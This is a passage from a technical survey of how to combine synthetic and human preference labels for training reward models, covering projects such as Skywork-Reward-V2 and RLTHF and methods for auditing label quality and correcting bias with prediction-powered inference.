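*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* compares two reward models trained on different subsets of the altered captions, one with edits that CLIP could detect and one with edits it could not. The two models were 0.6 points apart on the five main categories of Multimodal RewardBench. On VL-RewardBench, one was 6.4 points better at judging hallucinations and the other was 6.6 points better at judging reasoning. A developer who looked only at the first benchmark would have little reason to choose one over the other.

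Higher benchmark scores did not reliably lead to better selection either. When the researchers used the caption-trained reward models to pick the best of 16 captions, the chosen captions were no more accurate than the generator's single default caption. They then trained a new version on 3,462 pairs of the generators' own outputs, using automatic checks to decide which output was right. The captions it chose had a hallucination rate 5.1 points lower than the default captions, but its accuracy on VL-RewardBench was 61.5%, compared with 67.9% for the version it replaced.

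This is probably because the benchmark mostly compares answers from different models, while best-of-n selection requires ranking answers from a single model. One weakness of the hallucination result is that the same automatic check both labelled the caption pairs and measured the improvement. This version also relied on human work, since the check uses human annotations of the objects in each photograph and the other pairs used the answer keys of existing tests.

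After one round of DPO, the share of the generator's captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 44.6% to 39.0% with pairs chosen by a reward model, to 41.4% with pairs labelled by the automatic checks, and to 41.2% with randomly labelled pairs. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on the labels. Few comparisons of human and synthetic labels include a random-label control, although Li and colleagues' "longest as best" rule for VLFeedback served a similar purpose, and the real labels did clearly better than that rule.

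## Mixing human and synthetic labels, and auditing the result

Most developers could afford to combine synthetic labels with a limited number of human ones, so they have to decide where the human labels would help most. In some projects, people label a small set that guides the models. In others, they judge only the pairs that a model handles badly, as they did for the hard pairs in VA-Judger. Whichever design the developer chooses, people also have to check a sample of the finished corpus.

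### Skywork-Reward-V2: a small human set that guides the rest

The text-only project *Skywork-Reward-V2* (July 2025) started from about 40 million labeled preference pairs that other teams had published. Its researchers wanted to find out which labels to trust.

Language models first described each pair in the pool for human checking: the kind of task, whether the choice was objective, how controversial it was, what a good response needed, and how to judge that pair. Annotators checked the descriptions and picked the better response. They could use search engines and AI models, and had to use a search engine to check facts, but made the final decision themselves. The project calls the results gold labels.

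The first stage then repeated this loop eight times:

1. Train a reward model on labels from AI models, and test it on the gold pairs.
2. For each gold pair, retrieve similar unverified pairs, taking more where the reward model did badly. A wrong prediction brings in eight. If the reward model gives the human choice a probability p above 0.5, the number is 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, so p = 0.6 brings in four pairs and p = 0.9 brings in one.
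3. Have several AI models label the retrieved pairs, with repeated sampling and voting. Each prompt includes up to eight similar gold pairs as examples. These "silver" labels go into the next round of training.

This stage produced about a million pairs, and people fully verified fewer than 500,000 of them. Based on the team's weekly pace, given earlier, they probably verified nearer 100,000 over the project's nine months, at a total cost of about $8,000 to $82,000.

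The second stage used no new human labels. The researchers trained a separate "gold" reward model on the human-verified pairs alone. They kept a label if the gold model and either the AI judges or the best reward model from the first stage agreed with it. When the best reward model disagreed with a label, AI models judged the pair again, with human-verified pairs as examples. About 26 million pairs remained. Adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the 8-billion-parameter reward model's average on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6.

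To compare ways of labelling, the researchers had the gold pairs labelled again and measured agreement with the original gold labels:

| Labellers (2025, several AI models) | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI models and people | 87% | 77% |
| AI models and people, with similar gold pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

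Combining human and AI judgement did best, but the test favours this method because people made the gold labels with the help of AI tools, so a method that also combines the two is more likely to reproduce them. The 93% therefore measures agreement with the project's own labels, which may not be correct. Annotators also prioritised objective, uncontroversial pairs and skipped those they couldn't decide, so the table provides little evidence about pairs that are hard to judge.

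Better evidence comes from the reward models. When the eight rounds were rerun with AI labelling and reward-model filtering but no human guidance, the average benchmark score ended at 74.2, compared with 79.0 for the human-guided version and 72.2 for uncurated data. With reversed labels added, the gap between the AI-only and human-guided versions grew to 8.5 points (74.5 versus 83.0).

Human labels alone did not help much, however. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their curation raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4, a gain smaller than the 0.6-point difference that already existed between subsets of the data. Giving annotators the AI-written descriptions raised the score to 72.1, and the full protocol with search and AI tools raised it to 74.2. Most of the benefit came from giving people the means to check the responses. For pictures, that might be a zoom tool,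 a reference answer or an expert, but this experiment did not test these.

The researchers also checked the second stage by asking people about random samples of kept and reversed labels:

| Reward models used as the filter | People agreed with kept labels | People agreed with reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two older models combined | 71% | 60% |
| Best model from the first stage | 78% | 79% |
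| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Best and gold models combined | 86% | 92% |

The two older models were not much better than chance at choosing labels to reverse, but a filter trained on human-verified labels corrected far more labels than it damaged. This partly answers the worry that a reward-model filter only confirms its own mistakes. However, people still disagreed with 14% of the kept labels. The study reports neither the sample size nor how often people agreed with each other, so it is unclear how many of those labels are wrong.

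### Human labels with a model's reasons

For *RationalRewards*, Wang and colleagues divided the work differently. People supplied the preference labels, and Qwen3-VL-32B supplied the reasons. The researchers took 30,000 pairs of edited pictures and 50,000 pairs of generated ones from existing human-labelled datasets, then added reasons in three steps:

1. Show the model both pictures and the human label, and have it explain the preference. It scores each picture from 1 to 4 on faithfulness to the text, faithfulness to the source picture (for edits), physical and visual quality, and the rendering of any text.
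2. Remove the label and ask the model which picture its explanation favours. Keep the explanation only if the answer matches the human label. About 72% passed.
3. Train a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, to write the explanation and the verdict without seeing the label.

Reinforcement learning needs scores for single pictures, so the researchers also had the larger model score each picture on its own, using the accepted explanation as a hint.

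As a control, they trained the same small model on an equal amount of Qwen3-VL-32B's output without the human labels as anchors. These are the rates of agreement with human labels on three benchmarks:

| Model (2026) | Multimodal RewardBench 2, generated | Multimodal RewardBench 2, edited | EditReward-Bench | GenAI-Bench, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 59.4% | 61.7% | 51.9% | 50.1% |
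| Trained on the larger model's output only | 57.4% | 65.6% | 56.8% | 62.8% |
| Trained on human labels with reasons | 64.2% | 70.3% | 66.2% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B itself | 64.1% | 67.3% | 64.2% | 76.3% |

The small model trained with human labels matched or beat the larger model that wrote its explanations, which fits the idea that people added information the larger model lacked. The control lacked both the human labels and the check in step 2, so the labels may not be the only cause of the gain.

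That check is a consistency filter, so it tests whether an explanation supports the label, not whether the explanation is true. A model that has been given the label can invent a defect in the losing picture, and the explanation will still pass. The filter may also discard good human labels that the model can't explain, most likely for pairs where people notice something that Qwen3-VL-32B tends to miss.

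### Sending doubtful pairs to people

A developer can send the pairs that fail a consistency filter to human annotators instead of discarding them, which keeps more hard pairs in the corpus.

People also find it hard to agree on pairs that split the model's votes. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a text-only study of grammar correction, four annotators judged 50 pairs where three model votes were unanimous and 50 where they split two to one. The annotators reached a consensus on 62% of the unanimous pairs and 38% of the split ones. Replacing the model's label on a doubtful pair with one person's may therefore help little, so it makes sense to budget for several people per pair.

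Where the annotators reached a consensus, it contradicted 8 of the 19 split labels and 7 of the 31 unanimous ones. Sending only the split votes to people would therefore have left almost half of these errors in place. The numbers are small, but the financial study by Zhang, Gondara and Novikova shows the same problem on a larger scale. About a tenth of its answers were inconsistent, and sending those to people would have caught 40% of the errors, compared with about 10% for a random tenth. Errors are more common among inconsistent labels, but spending more on checking those labels won't catch the errors a model makes consistently.

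A model's stated or measured confidence has the same limitation, and some ways of prompting make it worse. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) had a language model rate responses from 1 to 5 and recorded the probability it gave to each score. When the model reasoned first, nearly all the probability went to one score, so the probabilities did little to distinguish doubtful ratings from safe ones. The researchers therefore had the model give the score without reasoning first.

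*SCOPE* (2026) uses human labels to set an uncertainty threshold that keeps the expected error rate among accepted labels below a chosen limit, such as 5%. This is safer than picking a threshold by eye because confident mistakes count towards the limit. But if a model makes many confident mistakes, a strict limit may leave very few labels to accept. The limit also applies only on average, so one kind of prompt can still have a much higher error rate.

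A trained reward model can instead choose which pairs people label. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label two text datasets, trained a reward model on the labels, and ranked the pairs by how strongly its scores supported each label. They kept the best-supported labels and reversed the most strongly contradicted ones. People then labelled pairs from the next part of the ranking, where the reward model's scores contradicted GPT-4o's labels less strongly. The researchers repeated the human-labelled pairs in the training data to give them more weight, retrained the reward model and ranked the pairs again.

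With people labelling 6% of the pairs in one dataset and 7% in the other, the reward model's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% on helpfulness and harmlessness, and from 78.8% to 88.0% on summaries. Without human labels it hardly improved. The researchers also used the labels for DPO and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare the results with the starting model:

| Labels used for DPO (2025) | Win rate, dialogue | Win rate, summaries |
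|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on chosen pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Choosing the pairs deliberately worked better than picking them at random, but the accuracy figures are suspiciously high. *Diffusion Reward Models* reports that people agree at most 73% of the time on the datasets behind both tests. By the earlier formula, even a model that always picked the majority choice would match about 84% of individual labels like these. The "human" labels in the experiment were therefore probably more regular than ordinary ones, and so easier to learn from a small sample.

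This method can also miss a bias that the reward model has learned from GPT-4o, because the biased labels look well supported. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues have people check some of the best-supported labels, but these checks cover less than 0.1% of the data. They might reveal a serious misunderstanding of the task, but not a moderate preference for long answers.

Carefully selecting which pairs people check doesn't always help much more than choosing them at random. *AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) used a small number of human checks to estimate which other decisions by a text judge were wrong. On coding questions, about 100 checks raised GPT-5.4's agreement with people from 63.9% to 67.2%. In a separate test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, human checks raised agreement by 3.3 points on selected pairs and 2.8 on random pairs. Random checks also measure how good the corpus is.

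### How many pairs to audit

An audit compares a sample of the labels with fresh human judgments. If the sample is random and n pairs show an agreement rate p, the 95% margin of error is about

margin = 1.96 × √[p × (1 − p) / n].

A check of 200 pairs, the size of the VLFeedback check, has a margin of error of 5.9 percentage points at 76% agreement, so the true rate could plausibly be between 70% and 82%. For 400 pairs at 75% agreement, the margin is 4.2 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs, and reducing it to 2 points at 75% agreement would take about 1,800. The size of the corpus hardly affects the margin, so 400 pairs are about as informative for 10 million labels as for 50,000.

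The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. Four answers to one prompt make six pairs, and the labels on those pairs tend to be right or wrong together, so it is better to draw one pair per prompt.

At least two people should judge each pair, because otherwise the audit can't measure how often people agree. At the prices given earlier, a 200-pair audit with three people per pair costs about $780 with crowdworkers and $12,500 with experts. Even the expert audit costs much less than having people label a whole corpus.

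### Which pairs to audit

The audit sample needs to include pairs that the model labelled confidently, since these make up most of the finished corpus and contain all the persistent errors. The simplest way to include them is to draw the sample before filtering and record what the filter does with each pair.

Suppose a developer draws 400 pairs, and the labelling model's first answer matches the human majority on 300 of them. An order filter then keeps 280 pairs, of which 40 have wrong labels, and discards 120, of which 60 do. The audit now gives three useful results:

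- The model is wrong on 25% of the original pairs.
- It is wrong on 14% of the kept pairs, with a margin of 4.1 points.
- The filter let through 40% of the errors.

An audit needs to cover both kept and discarded pairs, because the model's labels would look random if only the discarded pairs were checked, while the kept pairs alone wouldn't show how poorly it performs on the ones the filter removed.

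A random sample can still contain too few examples of an important group. If a tenth of a corpus is medical images, a sample of 200 includes about 20 medical pairs. At 60% agreement, the margin of error for those 20 is 21 points, too wide to be of much use. Sampling 100 medical pairs and 100 others reduces the medical margin to 9.6 points.

The developer then has to weight the groups by their true sizes. If agreement is 60% on medical pairs and 80% on the rest, the overall rate is 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 80 = 78%, while the unweighted average would be 70%. Sampling the groups equally widens the overall margin of error from 5.7 points to 7.1, which is usually acceptable if errors on medical images would do more harm.

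The same approach works for difficulty, with pairs from one generator grouped separately from pairs from two generators. Each task type also needs its own group when the reward model will have to judge the types separately.

### What to ask the auditors

Auditors shouldn't see the synthetic label, since it could sway them. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a suitable set-up for text. Its annotators saw the prompt, the reference answer, a short criterion and two anonymous responses, but not the models' names or the automatic scorer's preference. They could choose either response, a tie, or "both bad / cannot judge".

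The tie option matters because a forced choice hides how many pairs have no clear winner. In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues prove that no amount of forced-choice data can recover this share. For example, a 60–40 split could mean that 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, or that 30% prefer A, 20% prefer B, and the other half see no difference and split their choices 60–40. In the second case, a synthetic label for B is a much less serious mistake.

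If developers change the prompt or the filter after seeing the audit, they need a new sample to measure the result, because they may have tuned the pipeline to the pairs that people already checked.

### Correcting an estimate with a human-labelled subset

An audit can also correct statistics that a developer has calculated from synthetic labels. Suppose the developer wants to know how often people would prefer the longer answer. The labelling model picks the longer answer in 62% of 10,000 pairs, but it may have a length bias. People therefore judge a separate random sample of 400 pairs from the same source. On those 400, the model picks the longer answer 63% of the time and people pick it 55% of the time, so the model overstates the preference by 8 points. Subtracting this error from the large sample gives

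62% − (63% − 55%) = 54%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method, called prediction-powered inference, in 2023. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) recommends it as an alternative to building ever better judges. The developer accepts that the model is biased and uses the human labels to measure the bias and remove it from the estimate.

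The size of the human sample limits how precise the correction can be. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance as the sum of two parts: the variance of the model's labels divided by the number of those labels, and the variance of the model's errors divided by the number of human-labelled pairs. With 10,000 synthetic labels, the first part is already tiny, so raising the number to a million would reduce the margin of error in this example by only about a tenth of a point.

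How much the method saves therefore depends on how often the model and people agree. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a refinement called PPI++, which gives the model's labels a weight between 0 and 1. The weight falls towards 0 when those labels add no information. The table uses the example's percentages and varies the agreement rate. The 400 human labels alone would give a margin of error of 4.9 points.

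| Model–human agreement | Margin, basic correction | Margin, weighted correction | Human labels needed for the weighted margin without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.1 points | 3.0 points | about 1,060 |
| 80% | 4.4 points | 4.0 points | about 610 |
| 70% | 5.4 points | 4.5 points | about 470 |

At 90% agreement, the synthetic labels are worth more than 600 extra human labels. At 70%, which is closer to what multimodal models achieve on hard pairs, they are worth about 70 extra human labels, but the basic correction gives a less precise estimate than using the human labels alone.

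*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* cites evidence that the method can do worse than ordinary statistics when human labels are very scarce, and its software does not report judge-based results with fewer than 15 human labels. In its simulations, corrected tests kept false positives at the intended rate even when several biases combined, but tests on raw judge scores did not.

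The basic method needs a random sample of human labels. If people labelled only doubtful pairs, the measured error would be higher than the error in the rest of the corpus. Some newer methods choose the sample more carefully. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) divides it between types of response to narrow the margin of error, and *Metric Match* (2026) selects texts on which model and human scores should be related in much the same way as in the full set.

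The correction changes the estimate but leaves the labels as they were. In the example, the developer learns that people prefer the longer answer about 54% of the time, but 62% of the labels in the corpus still favour it, so a reward model trained on them will still learn the bias.

### What a dataset's creators should report

Published corpora often leave out a number that readers need to interpret the others, such as the human agreement rate missing from the first VLFeedback study and from VA-Judger. A useful report would include:

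- **The labelling process:** the model and its version, the date, the prompt, and the number of queries and orders per pair.
- **The share discarded:** a figure for each filtering step and each kind of pair, with ties counted separately from reversals.
- **The error rate among kept pairs:** the number of pairs audited, how the creators chose them, and the margin of error, with separate figures for hard pairs and for each main task.
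- **Human–human agreement on the same pairs:** who the annotators were, how many judged each pair, and whether they could call a tie.

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova also ask for the share of all errors that passed the filter, and the share of those on which the model gave the same wrong answer every time. Calculating the first share requires human labels on some discarded pairs, which is another reason to draw the audit sample before filtering.
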